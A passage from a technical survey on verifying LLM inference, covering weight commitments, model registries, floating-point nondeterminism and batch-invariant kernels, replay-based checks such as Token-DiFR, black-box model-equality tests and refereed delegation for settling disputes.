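A plain root like this one works well for public weights, because anyone can download them, rebuild the tree and expose a false root. In *Sable*, however, an outsider first has to repeat the conversion to integers, which takes under four minutes on one GPU for Qwen2.5-32B. The conversion uses some floating-point arithmetic, so a rare tie may round the other way on other hardware, and one changed integer gives an entirely different root. An auditor whose root doesn't match would have to compare the integer weights to find out whether the cause was a tie or a different model.

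A plain root lets anyone check a guess about secret weights. Someone who suspects that a closed product is a renamed open model can hash the open model and compare the roots. A secret system prompt is even more exposed, since it may be short enough to guess. A hiding commitment prevents these checks by adding a salt, a secret random value, to each block before hashing, so that h₃ becomes H(s₃ ‖ W₃). Without s₃, no one can confirm even a correct guess at W₃.

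Salts don't protect leaves that the provider opens. Each proof in *Sable* opens 153 random leaves out of up to 4.2 million. Because the weights are encoded with an error-correcting code, anyone who collects half the leaves can work out the rest, so enough proofs would leak a closed model's weights. Song checks the opened leaves inside a zero-knowledge proof, so the verifier learns their positions but not their contents, and the provider can make any number of proofs. One commitment in FlashProve, by contrast, can serve at most 688,127 batches, according to *Sable*.

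The model_id in Song's design is a salted hash of three commitments, which cover the weights in the form that the proofs use, the weights exactly as the servers store them, and the settings that change often, such as hidden prompts. A one-time setup proof shows that the two forms of the weights agree. This proof took an hour on one GPU for a Qwen3 model with only 0.6 billion parameters. If a provider edits its system prompt, it can keep the commitments to the weights, but the model_id changes and, in the first implementation, the provider has to run the setup proof again.

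### Linking a commitment to a model's name

An outsider can't recompute a hiding commitment to learn what it contains. Gong, Liu and Li (2026), in *Hollow-LLM Attack*, point out that a proof with secret weights shows only that an output came from the weights the provider committed to, not that those weights match an outside reference model.

The customer has paid for "model X", but, as Lim and Yong (2026) write in *Seal, Then Sample*, "a commitment binds particular weights, not a marketing name". If customers rely on a routing service, like the one Anthropic mentions, to tell them which commitment belongs to model X, the service can give them a cheaper model's commitment, and every proof will pass.

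In Lim and Yong's scheme, a registrar links model names to commitments, a worker runs the model, and an auditor holds an authenticated copy of the registrar's record. If one company is both registrar and worker, someone outside it has to check the model's identity. Their prototype publishes hashes of the main weight matrices and of the scaling factors for intermediate values. A registry would also have to add the normalization parameters, the tokenizer revision, the rules for choosing tokens and the software version.

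Customers also need to know how closely the registered version matches the original model. Lim and Yong's system converts models to integer arithmetic. In early tests with a small model, TinyLlama, the conversion limited the values passing between layers to 12 bits, and the model produced nonsense. A provider could still have committed to that version and proved its outputs. With about 24 bits, the integer version chose the same most likely token as the floating-point model at roughly 85% of 334,705 test positions. Lim and Yong treat this agreement as something to report for each registered version, separately from whether the proofs are sound.

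ERC-7992, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain, is one possible format for a registry. A program on the blockchain gives each model a number, the modelId, and stores a hash of its weights and architecture. It also stores a hash of the equations that the proof checks, a hash of the key for checking proofs, an identifier for the proof system, and an optional link to further information. Only the model's owner may update or withdraw the entry. When the owner updates it, the registry publishes the old and new commitments together.

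The format has no field for the model's name. The linked information could include a name, but the owner writes that information, so customers would still have to learn the real modelId from the company through a channel they already trust. The format also has no separate fields for the tokenizer, the prompt template or the stopping rule, so a provider would have to build these into the equations or include them in the committed input.

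The proposal lets each registry decide whether a new version keeps its modelId or gets a new one, as long as the registry documents its policy. Suppose a bank tests a model and the owner then updates the commitment under the same modelId. If the bank's software checks only the modelId, it will accept proofs about weights that the bank has never tested. The proposal, which calls this problem "Model Commitment Drift", advises users to record the commitment's hashes along with the modelId. The bank's software can then refuse the new version until someone has tested it.

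Under ERC-7992, the verifying program must reject any proof first submitted after the model is withdrawn, even if the answer was correct. An optional extension stores answers that have already passed verification, but the customer has to submit them while the model is still active.

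## Why the same model can give different outputs, and how runs are made repeatable

Two honest servers can load the same committed weights, receive the same prompt, seed and sampling settings, and still return different text. They may add the same numbers in a different order and so round them differently. A commitment to the weights does not fix the order of addition.

### Rounding and the order of addition

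Most models calculate with floating-point numbers, which, like numbers in scientific notation, have a limited number of significant digits and an exponent. The 32-bit format FP32 keeps 24 significant binary digits, while BF16, the 16-bit format in which many language models run, keeps eight. Between 1 and 2, neighboring BF16 numbers are 0.0078125 apart, so the processor rounds 1.003 down to 1 and 1.005 up to 1.0078125.

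Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, show what this does to the sum of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16:

- Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043. Adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078125.
- Adding 0.0016 and 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1. Adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1.

In FP32 both orders give about 1.0043. The extra digits reduce the discrepancy but don't eliminate it. Even in FP32, 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.2 and 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.1 differ in the last binary digit. Floating-point addition is not associative, meaning that (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c).

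Each value in the output of a matrix multiplication is a sum, often of thousands of products. A GPU may split such a sum among several of its cores and then combine the partial sums, so splitting the work differently can change the result.

### How a rounding error changes an answer

An error in one layer of the network passes into the next and eventually reaches the logits. It usually doesn't change which token is chosen, because the most likely token is well ahead of the others. But Yuan and colleagues show a case where one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another run on the same question gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Greedy decoding therefore produced a different word in each run, and the two answers diverged from there.

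In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) generated 512-token answers one request at a time, then repeated the requests on a busy server. The two versions of an answer often matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference. After that, most differed again almost immediately.

Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, worked out how often tokens should flip. Let g be the gap between the two highest logits, and Δ the amount by which this gap changes from one type of GPU to another. The two tokens can swap only if |Δ| is larger than g, and only if the change goes in the right direction. The chance of a flip at each token is therefore about

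p = ½ · P(g < |Δ|),

and the chance that two answers of L tokens differ is 1 − (1 − p)ᴸ.

In their data, the share of tokens with a gap below some small x was between 0.06x and 0.17x. BF16 typically moved the gap by 0.063. If the share is 0.1x, p is about 0.3%, and a 500-token answer has roughly a 79% chance of changing. In the actual tests, between 31% and 100% of the problems in each benchmark produced different tokens on at least one pair of three GPU types. The formula also implies that an error one tenth the size causes about one tenth as many flips, so no finite precision eliminates them completely.

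### Why other people's requests matter

In September 2025, Horace He argued in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that GPU timing, a common explanation, is not why a language model's outputs vary. A GPU's cores finish in an unpredictable order, and some kernels add the cores' results as they arrive, so the sum can vary. But a model's normal forward pass doesn't use those kernels. If a GPU repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times, it produces the same bits each time.

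Servers process many users' requests together in a batch because this uses the GPU more efficiently, and the size of the batch varies. In a large batch, there are enough sums for each core to compute whole ones. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores. The order in which the numbers in a user's request are added therefore depends on how many other people are using the service, and the rounding changes with the order. No text leaks from one request to another.

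In one experiment, a Qwen model produced 80 different outputs from 1,000 identical requests. The prompt was "Tell me about Richard Feynman", and the first 102 tokens were the same every time. The outputs first differed in how they named Feynman's birthplace, with 992 continuing "Queens, New York" and eight "New York City". They diverged further after that, and the most common complete answer appeared only 78 times. With kernels whose results do not depend on batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

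*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports bit-identical outputs whenever the GPU model, software versions, number format, kernels and division of the model among GPUs stayed fixed. Adding other requests to the batch generally changed the output, but it had no effect during prefill for prompts longer than 4,000 tokens.

### What this does to test scores

Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on benchmarks. They ran four models with greedy decoding in 12 configurations, combining two GPU types (NVIDIA's L40S and A100), two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. The table gives the standard deviation across these configurations on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition math problems. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B writes out long reasoning before it answers, unlike Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. FP16 is a 16-bit number format with 11 significant binary digits.

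| Format | DeepSeek model: accuracy (points) | DeepSeek model: length (tokens) | Qwen model: accuracy (points) | Qwen model: length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 9.15 | 9,190 | 1.71 | 211 |
| FP16 | 5.74 | 5,990 | 0 | 48 |
| FP32 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The paper summarizes the first figure as accuracy varying by "up to 9%", which understates the variation. With a standard deviation of 9.15 points over 12 runs, the best and worst must be at least 17 points apart. An audit with a pass mark could therefore fail a model on one server and pass it on another. In the DeepSeek model's long reasoning, an early flip can affect thousands of later tokens, which is probably why its accuracy varies so much more. Even with FP32, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.12 points on MATH500, another mathematics benchmark.

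### Kernels that ignore the batch

A batch-invariant kernel adds the terms of each sum in the same order whatever the batch size. For matrix multiplication, Thinking Machines Lab divides the work the same way for all matrix shapes, which reduces speed by about 20%. Attention, the step in which the model relates a token to all the earlier ones, is harder because the number of earlier tokens keeps growing. Ordinary software divides them into enough equal pieces to keep the GPU busy. The batch-invariant version fixes the size of the pieces, so 1,000 earlier tokens always become three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

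In the first test of the full system, 1,000 short requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. Two widely used open-source serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, soon adopted the method. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that the method made requests take 34% longer on average with SGLang's two faster attention kernels. Gond and colleagues found that an early version of SGLang's deterministic mode lost 24 to 36% of its throughput on large offline jobs. When only one of 11 simultaneous requests needed determinism, throughput fell by more than half, from 931 tokens a second to 415, because the slower kernels had to serve the whole batch.

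Later figures for the overhead of batch-invariant kernels vary widely. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large Chinese model, describes using them throughout training and inference, and reports negligible overhead when generating tokens. The model's developers wrote two attention kernels for different loads and made both add numbers in the same order. By contrast, *CoRun* (2026) found that batch-invariant versions of three common operations took 2.1 to 5.6 times as long as the standard versions. The overhead seems to depend mostly on how much work engineers have put into the kernels for a particular model and chip.

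vLLM and SGLang have both expanded their support for repeatable runs since 2025. According to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, the feature is still in beta but runs on NVIDIA GPUs from the A100's generation onward, AMD's Instinct GPUs and Intel's accelerators. The vLLM developers have tested it on models including DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* describes a similar mode that an operator turns on when starting the server. The mode also works at temperatures above zero, where the same seed always gives the same answer.

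*Vosti* (2026) found mismatched logits in both vLLM's batch-invariant mode and SGLang's deterministic mode. Its tests varied the batch size, how the server split long prompts into chunks, and whether the server reused stored work from an earlier request with the same beginning. They also compared prefill with token-by-token generation. This comparison matters most for verification, because a provider generates an answer token by token while a verifier normally replays it with prefill. *Vosti* also presents its own inference system, which passed all 5,488 bit-for-bit comparisons on seven Llama and Gemma models.

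Another approach keeps the standard kernels and makes every batch the same shape. Most of these kernels give a request the same result at any position in a batch, as long as the batch's shape is fixed. *BlockLock* (2026) therefore always generates tokens in batches of 256 slots and fills unused slots with padding. This wastes computation when a server has few requests, and two servers that use different batch sizes may still give different outputs for the same request.

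### LLM-42: decode, verify and roll back

Gond and colleagues' system, LLM-42, lets the server generate tokens with its ordinary fast kernels and corrects them afterwards. Suppose the server has one token that it knows to be repeatable:

1. It generates three more tokens at full speed, in whatever batch is convenient.
2. It puts all four tokens through the model again in one pass of a fixed shape. Because the shape never changes, neither does the order of addition. This pass gives the model's choice for the token after each of the four.
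3. If the three fast tokens match, the server accepts them, along with a fourth new token from the fixed-shape pass. If the second one differs, the server keeps the first, replaces the second with the choice from the fixed-shape pass, and discards the third.
4. It overwrites the stored attention data from the fast run with data from the fixed-shape pass, so that old rounding errors can't affect later tokens.

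Users see only accepted tokens. The method works because any one token rarely flips. In tests with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on NVIDIA H100 GPUs, the server regenerated at most 11% of tokens, and usually far fewer. Requests that don't need determinism skip the extra pass. With one deterministic request in a batch of 11, LLM-42 generated 911 tokens a second, compared with SGLang's 415.

The server runs this check on itself, so the check gives a customer no evidence. It only makes the output repeatable, so that an outsider with the weights could verify the output later.

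### Getting the same bits on different hardware

Cooper and colleagues point out that LLM-42 and Thinking Machines Lab's kernels work only within one type of GPU. A batch-invariant mode that runs on both NVIDIA and AMD chips may still give different outputs on each. This matters for refereed delegation, which works only if honest servers agree exactly. In *Verde* (2025), Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues at Gensyn, a decentralized machine-learning company, adapted refereed delegation to machine learning and built RepOps, a library of operations that give the same bits on different hardware.

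Fixing the order of addition is only part of the job. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, describe a later version of RepOps that covers ordinary processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Apple GPUs. It also settles three other differences:

- Some chips compute a × b + c in one step and round once, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. RepOps always rounds twice.
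- Apple GPUs treat extremely small numbers as zero, while other chips keep them by default. RepOps makes every chip treat them as zero.
- Different chips produce different random numbers from the same seed. RepOps calculates each random number directly from the seed and its position in the sequence.

Arun and colleagues measured an overhead of about 60% for inference with a one-billion-parameter Llama model on an A100. Donaghy and colleagues found that training a model with RepOps was 12.2 times slower than with ordinary software in BF16 on a single eight-GPU machine. Because that figure compares training against a heavily optimized baseline, it doesn't show that inference has become slower.

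Cooper and colleagues' ReproFuse covers only a model's linear layers, the large matrix multiplications that make up most of the computation. It stores weights in BF16, converts them to FP32 as the chip reads them, and avoids tensor cores, the GPU's fast matrix units, because their rounding is undocumented and varies between generations. It also turns off autotuning, in which software tries several versions of a kernel and keeps the fastest. When the researchers ran the same tuning search on three GPU types, it picked the same version on all three for only three of nine matrix shapes.

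With ReproFuse, the linear layers gave identical bits on the A100, L40S and H100 in all seven test cases. In full runs of three models on four benchmarks, results differed between the three GPUs on only one problem. The H100's attention kernel, which ReproFuse doesn't control, introduced a difference of about 0.00000006 in the first layer that grew until it broke an exact tie. ReproFuse ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast, an earlier method from Yuan and colleagues that also calculates in FP32, but this comparison doesn't measure its speed relative to ordinary BF16.

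ReproFuse and RepOps would give different results, because ReproFuse rounds a × b + c once and RepOps rounds it twice. An execution contract therefore has to specify the library as well as the number format. The prompt can also differ between runs. Cooper and colleagues found that one Llama model's prompt template inserts the current date, and in tests that ran past midnight, this alone caused up to 37.6% of prompts to get different answers on different GPUs.

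### Exact integers

Whole numbers add up to the same total in any order, as long as the total fits in the space available to store it. This is why the integer program tritify could give identical logits on an Apple chip and an AMD chip without having to add the numbers in the same order on both.

A model that uses integers for only part of its calculation may still give different outputs. Many 8-bit models multiply integers and then convert the result with a floating-point scale factor, and kernels can round differently in that conversion. *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) describes pairs of kernels that are each perfectly repeatable but give different results from each other. Its remedy is to allow only powers of two as scale factors. Multiplying a floating-point number by a power of two normally changes only its exponent, so nothing needs rounding.

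A fully integer model avoids the problem but usually loses some accuracy. Integers can also make repeatable runs faster. In Donaghy and colleagues' tests on one machine, training with RepOps was about 1.8 times as fast with 8-bit integers as with BF16.

### Three grades of agreement

When repeated runs produce identical bits, the simplest check is to compare hashes. The provider publishes a hash of its output or intermediate values, and the verifier repeats the run to see whether it gets the same hash. Even one mismatch shows that somebody broke the execution contract or that a machine malfunctioned. The verifier needs hardware that the contract covers, which for batch-invariant kernels means the same type of GPU as the provider's.

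If two runs agree only within a tolerance, the verifier can't compare them by hash, because nearly equal numbers have completely different hashes. The verifier needs the numbers themselves and a limit on how far they may differ. Comparing the final texts won't work either, since a tiny numerical difference can change which token is chosen. The verifier has to compare logits on the same sequence of tokens.

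Two runs agree in the weakest useful sense if they produce each possible answer with the same frequency. A customer who doesn't know the seed can't test for anything stricter. Checking the frequencies takes a statistical test on many answers, like the one in *API-TAIL*. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) also describes semantic stability, in which the wording may change but the meaning stays the same. That may satisfy a user, but it is poor evidence of which model ran.

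### Whether exact repeatability is worth the cost

Thinking Machines Lab argues that engineers should treat unrepeatable output as a bug to fix. Part of its case comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from answers it generated. In one experiment, training collapsed partway through because of small numerical differences between the software that generated the answers and the software that trained the model. Training went smoothly when the two programs' numerical results matched bit for bit, although a standard statistical correction also prevented the collapse.

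Joshi and colleagues take the opposite view. They argue that a language model defines a probability for every possible answer, and that reducing this to a single answer hides what the model might do. A safety test that checks only one answer per prompt can miss a dangerous answer that appears once in a hundred tries. This is a good argument against relying on greedy decoding, but not against making the arithmetic repeatable, because SGLang's deterministic mode can sample a hundred different answers with a hundred seeds, and a verifier can reproduce each one.

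The throughput objection is stronger. Gond and colleagues argue that most requests don't need repeatable answers and that a server shouldn't slow down all of them for a few. Their solution lets users mark the requests that need repeatable answers. This suits a developer testing software, but it is less suitable for catching a dishonest provider, who could behave well on the marked requests and cheat on the rest. If the verifier instead chooses which answers to check after receiving them, every request has to be repeatable. When Gond and colleagues tested LLM-42 with every request repeatable, it was faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in seven of eight workloads and 6% slower in the other.

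## Checking by running the model again

A verifier that has the weights, the complete input and the seed can check an output by running the model again. If honest runs always produce the same bits, the verifier only has to check that the two outputs are identical. Otherwise, it has to decide how much difference to allow.

### Exact replay

EigenAI, a service from the blockchain company Eigen Labs, uses exact replay. Each request specifies the model, the software package that runs it, the type of GPU, the driver version, the sampling rule and the seed. The provider runs the request, signs hashes of the request and the output, and publishes them with an encrypted copy of the data. During a set challenge window, anyone can demand a re-run. If the new output differs by even one byte, the provider loses money it deposited in advance.

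In Eigen Labs' tests, two machines with H100 GPUs ran 1,000 prompts repeatedly, and every hash of the prompt, logits and tokens matched across 10,000 runs. None matched between an A100 and an H100, so a verifier needs the same type of GPU as the provider. The developers also traced some mismatches to faulty memory chips, and now require error-correcting memory. Repeatable arithmetic made responses 1.8% slower in batches of eight requests, but this doesn't show the slowdown on a busy server that processes hundreds at once.

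According to *EigenAI*, one honest verifier is enough to detect fraud, but a committee of verifiers decides whether to punish the provider. The committee repeats the request and votes, and the provider passes only if at least two thirds of the members find a match. The system therefore assumes that honest parties hold at least two thirds of the money verifiers deposited. If dishonest members made up more than a third of a committee, they could take an honest provider's deposit.

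A match shows that the provider followed the execution contract. If the contract specifies software with a bug, the verifier's copy will reproduce the bug and the output bytes will still match.

### Why checking costs less than generating

A verifier can run one prefill pass over the prompt and the claimed answer. This is faster than generating the answer again because the chip reads the model's weights from memory once and uses them for many tokens. During generation, it has to read the weights for each new token, and it often spends longer reading than calculating.

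One prefill pass is enough to check the whole answer. If each token is the one the verifier's copy of the model would choose given the prompt and the tokens before it, the copy would have generated the same answer. Prefill also limits the effect of a single difference. If the verifier generated its own answer and chose a different token at position 40, the rest of the two texts would be hard to compare. With prefill, the verifier notes the difference at position 40 and then judges position 41 using the provider's earlier tokens.

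Prefill and generation can round differently, so a verifier that compares logits bit for bit must either use software that gives the same results for both or generate the answer again, as EigenAI's verifiers do.

### How many answers to check

A verifier can learn a lot about a provider from a small random sample. Suppose the provider cheats on a fraction q of its requests, and the verifier picks n requests at random and checks each one perfectly. Each check has a probability of 1 − q of landing on an honest answer. The probability that all n do is (1 − q)ⁿ, so the chance of catching the provider at least once is

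1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If the provider cheats on 2% of requests, 100 checks have about an 87% chance of catching it, and 228 checks have a 99% chance. These figures hardly change whether the service answers ten thousand requests a day or ten million, so replay can add little computation overall even though each check takes a large share of the computation used for the original request.

Many checks expose a bad answer only with some probability t. In that case, qt replaces q in the formula, and keeping the chance of a miss below δ takes about ln(1/δ)/(qt) checks. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) uses this formula to set the number of queries for tests that use only a model's text. With q at 2%, t at 10% and δ at 1%, the verifier needs about 2,300 checks, compared with 228 if every check exposed a bad answer.

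The formula holds only if the provider can't tell which requests the verifier will check, so the verifier should choose them from ordinary traffic after the answers arrive. Sampling also does little against a provider that cheats rarely but on important requests, such as one that decides an insurance claim. If one answer in a million is false, 228 checks have a 0.02% chance of finding a false one.

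### Token-DiFR: scoring small differences

Many services can't guarantee bit-identical results, and a verifier may not own the provider's type of GPU. Karvonen and colleagues designed their replay test, Token-DiFR, for these cases. The provider and the verifier share the sampling seed, so both add the same noise to each token's logit. They can choose different tokens only if their logits differ.

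At each position, let c be the token that the provider claims and v the token that the verifier's copy would pick. The score is

s = (ℓᵥ + T·gᵥ) − (ℓ_c + T·g_c),

where the logits ℓ come from the verifier's copy, g is the shared noise and T is the temperature. The score is zero if the two tokens are the same. Otherwise it measures how far the claimed token fell behind the verifier's choice.

In the earlier sampling example, the three tokens have logits of 2, 1 and 0, the temperature is 1, and the noise is −0.3, 1.2 and 0.4. The verifier's totals are 1.7, 2.2 and 0.4, so it expects the second token. An honest provider sends that token and scores zero. If the provider instead runs a 4-bit copy of the model that gives logits of 2.6, 1.0 and 0.1, the same noise produces totals of 2.3, 2.2 and 0.5, so it sends the first token. The verifier scores this at 2.2 − 1.7 = 0.5, the difference between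 its own totals for the second and first tokens.

Honest providers sometimes score above zero too. If the top two totals are 3.02 and 3.00, a slight difference in rounding can reverse them, but the score will be only 0.02. A cheaper model tends to produce more and larger mismatches.

One token is rarely enough to tell these cases apart, so the verifier averages the scores over a batch. Suppose an honest provider mismatches on six of 300 tokens, with an average score of 0.02 on those tokens, and a dishonest one mismatches on 15, with an average of 0.3. Over the whole batch, the honest provider's average is 0.0004 and the dishonest provider's is 0.015, nearly forty times as high.

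The verifier sets a threshold for the scores, based on scores from trusted machines. It also caps each token's score. Without a cap, a claimed token would score infinity if the verifier's top-k or top-p step had removed it, and one such token could make a whole batch fail the check. A low cap works better for detecting a compressed model, which causes many small errors, while a high cap works better for detecting a rare bug that causes a few large ones. Choosing the cap well sometimes reduced the number of tokens needed by a factor of more than five.

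### How well Token-DiFR works

Karvonen and colleagues tested three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters on 2,000 chat prompts and collected about a million tokens for each configuration. They measured detection by AUC, the area under a curve that plots the share of dishonest batches caught against the share of honest batches wrongly flagged. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. They used only the part of the curve where the test flags at most 1% of honest batches.

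Honest providers matched the verifier on over 98% of tokens, and the test detected 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 output tokens, less than one long answer. Detecting a provider that stored its attention data in 8 bits took roughly 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. Such small changes often leave over 95% of tokens the same as the correct configuration would have produced, and a matching token is no evidence of a fault. At these batch sizes, the verdict applies to the whole batch and doesn't show which answer was wrong.

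Mixed hardware made detection harder, especially for Qwen3-30B-A3B, which sends each token through only some of its parts. Small numerical differences can change which parts it uses. When the honest baseline included both A100 and H200 GPUs, the standard version of the test still caught 4-bit weights after a few thousand tokens. But it could not reliably catch a temperature of 1.1 in place of 1.0, or a simulated bug that chose at random between the top two tokens 1% of the time. Both became detectable when the verifier used the same hardware and software as the provider. Giving more weight to rare large errors when combining the scores also restored strong detection of the bug.

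With the same model, Hugging Face's software ran the correct weights at the correct precision, but its scores differed from vLLM's by about as much as scores computed with 8-bit attention data did. It was therefore unclear whether a provider using that software should count as honest. The researchers left the software out of their main baseline. Including it would have let providers use 8-bit attention data unnoticed, but excluding it means the test could flag someone who runs the right model on ordinary software. Statistical tests can't determine which choice is better, so the specification has to name the acceptable software.

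A simpler test measures how surprising the tokens are under the advertised model, without using the seed. Karvonen and colleagues found that it needs five to ten times as many samples to detect faults such as quantization. The test is also easy to fool. When they adjusted the temperature of a 4-bit model until its average surprise matched the original model's, the test did little better than guessing, while Token-DiFR still detected the 4-bit model.

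Token-DiFR requires the provider to accept a seed with each request and to publish how its software turns the seed into noise. vLLM already does both. If a provider doesn't, a customer can still send requests at temperature zero, where sampling uses no noise, and check that each token was the most likely one. That can catch an honest mistake, such as a wrong prompt format, but a dishonest provider could run the right model at temperature zero and a cheaper one for everything else. The researchers didn't test services in which a small model drafts tokens for a large one.

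### Tests that see only the text

Without the seed, a verifier can only compare how often different answers appear. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) do this with a two-sample test. The verifier collects answers from the service and from a trusted copy of the model, then tests whether both sets could come from the same distribution.

Their best test counts the positions at which two answers have the same token, and uses the count as a measure of similarity. It then computes

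(average similarity within the trusted sample) + (average similarity within the service's sample) − 2 × (average similarity between the samples).

The test's measure of difference is close to zero if the two sources are the same, and grows as they differ more. With 25 prompts, an average of ten answers to each, and answers of up to 50 tokens, the test had a median power (the probability of flagging a model that differs) of 77.4% against compressed and watermarked models. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues used it on 31 commercial services offering Llama models, for less than a dollar each, and flagged 11. Some of the 11 were further from Meta's published weights than an entirely different model would have been.

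Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, needed only one answer per prompt from the service. For each of 100 ordinary chat prompts, they generated 100 answers with a trusted copy of the model. They scored each answer, including the service's, by how far down the trusted model's list of likely tokens its words tended to be. If the service's answer scores higher than 37 of the 100 trusted answers, its rank is 0.37. When the service runs the right model, the ranks spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the test checks for departures from that pattern. Because the prompts come from real conversations and none is repeated, a provider has little chance of recognizing the audit.

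The test had moderate success with three models compressed to 4 bits. Its power, averaged over all the shares of traffic that a provider might divert to the compressed model, was between 0.39 and 0.64. With 8-bit copies of Gemma and Mistral, its power was about 0.05, which is the same as its false-alarm rate and so no better than chance. Karvonen and colleagues report that Token-DiFR detects 8-bit models within a few thousand tokens. Zhu and colleagues did not test their method against a provider that knows exactly how it works.

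Formatting can skew these tests. One service left out the space at the start of each answer, and the test from Gao and colleagues flagged it every time. After Zhu and colleagues put the space back, that test flagged the service in only about a fifth of trials. The missing space had little effect on the rank test.

A customer can't check a closed model against public weights, but can compare a reseller's answers with those of the official service. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) does this with questions about facts that a model can barely recall, because each model has its own pattern of right answers and repeatable mistakes on such questions. The method detected all 155 substitutions that would have saved a provider money and flagged none of the 16 honest controls. In simulations, it caught 95% of resellers that diverted 15% of their traffic. It also flagged seven of 28 real services.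 Once the auditor has collected reference answers, an audit of GPT-6 Astra costs about $0.67. The method doesn't help a customer who doubts the official service itself, since the reference answers come from that service.

Passing one of these tests is weak evidence that a provider is honest. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial resellers, warns against treating a pass in Gao and colleagues' test as proof that a service runs the right model, because the test covers only the sampled prompts. A provider could double how often its model recommends a sponsor's hotel, from 2% to 4%, without affecting the results of a test that asks the model to continue Wikipedia articles. Even on hotel questions, no single recommendation would look wrong, because the unaltered model sometimes gives it too. With a shared seed, the verifier would know which of those recommendations the model should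 have made.

### Settling a dispute without repeating the whole run

Replay gives the verifier its own result, but it doesn't persuade anyone else. If a customer says that the provider's answer is wrong, an outsider who can't run the model has two conflicting claims and no way to choose between them. Refereed delegation lets a referee with little computing power decide. It works as follows:

1. The two parties run the same computation, and each keeps a trace of its intermediate states. They agree on the starting state and disagree on the final one.
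2. The referee asks both for a hash of their state at the halfway point.
3. If the hashes match, the parties agreed up to there and the disagreement arose in the second half. If they differ, it arose in the first half.
4. The referee halves the remaining stretch in the same way until it reaches a single step, with the same state before it and different states after it.
5. The referee carries out that step and rules against whoever got it wrong.

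An honest party always wins, because its result for the final step is correct. For a computation of N steps, the search takes about log₂ N rounds. If a model uses 3,000 operations per token, a 500-token answer takes 1.5 million operations, and the search takes 21 rounds. Doubling the length of the answer adds one round. If the referee asks for enough hashes in each round to divide the stretch into k parts, the number of rounds falls to about log_k N.

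The referee doesn't have to know which provider is honest, or even whether most are. With three providers, it can settle disputes in pairs, and it reaches the correct answer if at least one provider is honest. If all of them are dishonest, it accepts a false answer, because it can expose every provider except the last one left, as Arun and colleagues acknowledge.

### From opML to Verde

People disagree about who should act as referee. Blockchain developers use a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain where everyone can see its result. Running calculations on a blockchain is extremely expensive, so a contract can referee only if the last step needs very little computation. These systems are called optimistic because they accept every result unless someone challenges it in time.

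opML is an early system for machine learning. In *opML is All You Need*, Conway and Yao begin with a version that runs the whole model inside a simple simulated computer, one instruction at a time, so that the contract can repeat any single instruction. A dispute over a small network that recognizes handwritten digits took less than a minute. But the simulated computer can't use a GPU, which makes it far too slow for a large model.

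The second version of opML splits the search into two stages. The parties first search through the model's operations, such as its matrix multiplications, which they can run at normal speed. Once they find the operation where they disagree, they run only that one in a simulated computer and search through its instructions. A dispute over a Llama model with seven billion parameters took up to 20 minutes on an ordinary PC without a GPU. To ensure that honest parties agree, opML uses integers with a fixed scale and software that imitates floating-point arithmetic in the same way on every machine.

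Verde, from Arun and colleagues (2025), stops at the level of operations. It treats the model as a graph in which each node is one operation, and each party records five things about every node: where its inputs come from, where its outputs go, which operation it performs, and the hashes of its input and output data. Both parties send the referee a hash of each record, and the referee looks for the first pair that differs. The parties then reveal the two records, and the reason for the difference determines what the referee does:

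- If the operations or connections differ, the referee compares them with the agreed model.
- If the input data differ, the referee checks the hashes against the committed weights or the output of an earlier node.
- If only the outputs differ, the referee performs the operation.

Only the last case requires any real calculation, about a hundredth of the computation needed to run the model. The providers do the rest of the work. At least two of them must do every job, and Verde needs the RepOps library to make their results identical. RepOps roughly doubled the running time of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on an A100, and this version worked only for models that fit on one GPU.

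Arun and colleagues considered refereed delegation a good tradeoff in early 2025, when they estimated that a cryptographic proof took at least 10,000 times as much computation as the original inference. Anthropic's FlashProve has since reduced that to between 70 and 95 times for a much larger model. Refereed delegation still takes less computation, but the gap has narrowed enough to make proofs an option for important answers.

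### Disputes with a tolerance

Verde and opML replace ordinary GPU arithmetic so that honest parties get exactly the same result. *TAO* (October 2025) keeps the ordinary kernels and sets a tolerance for each operation. The tolerance is hard to choose because it must be loose enough not to penalize honest providers for small numerical differences, but tight enough to stop a dishonest provider from changing the answer.

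The theory of floating-point arithmetic gives a safe upper limit. If a computer adds n numbers one after another, the error is at most

(n − 1)u / (1 − (n − 1)u) × (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|),

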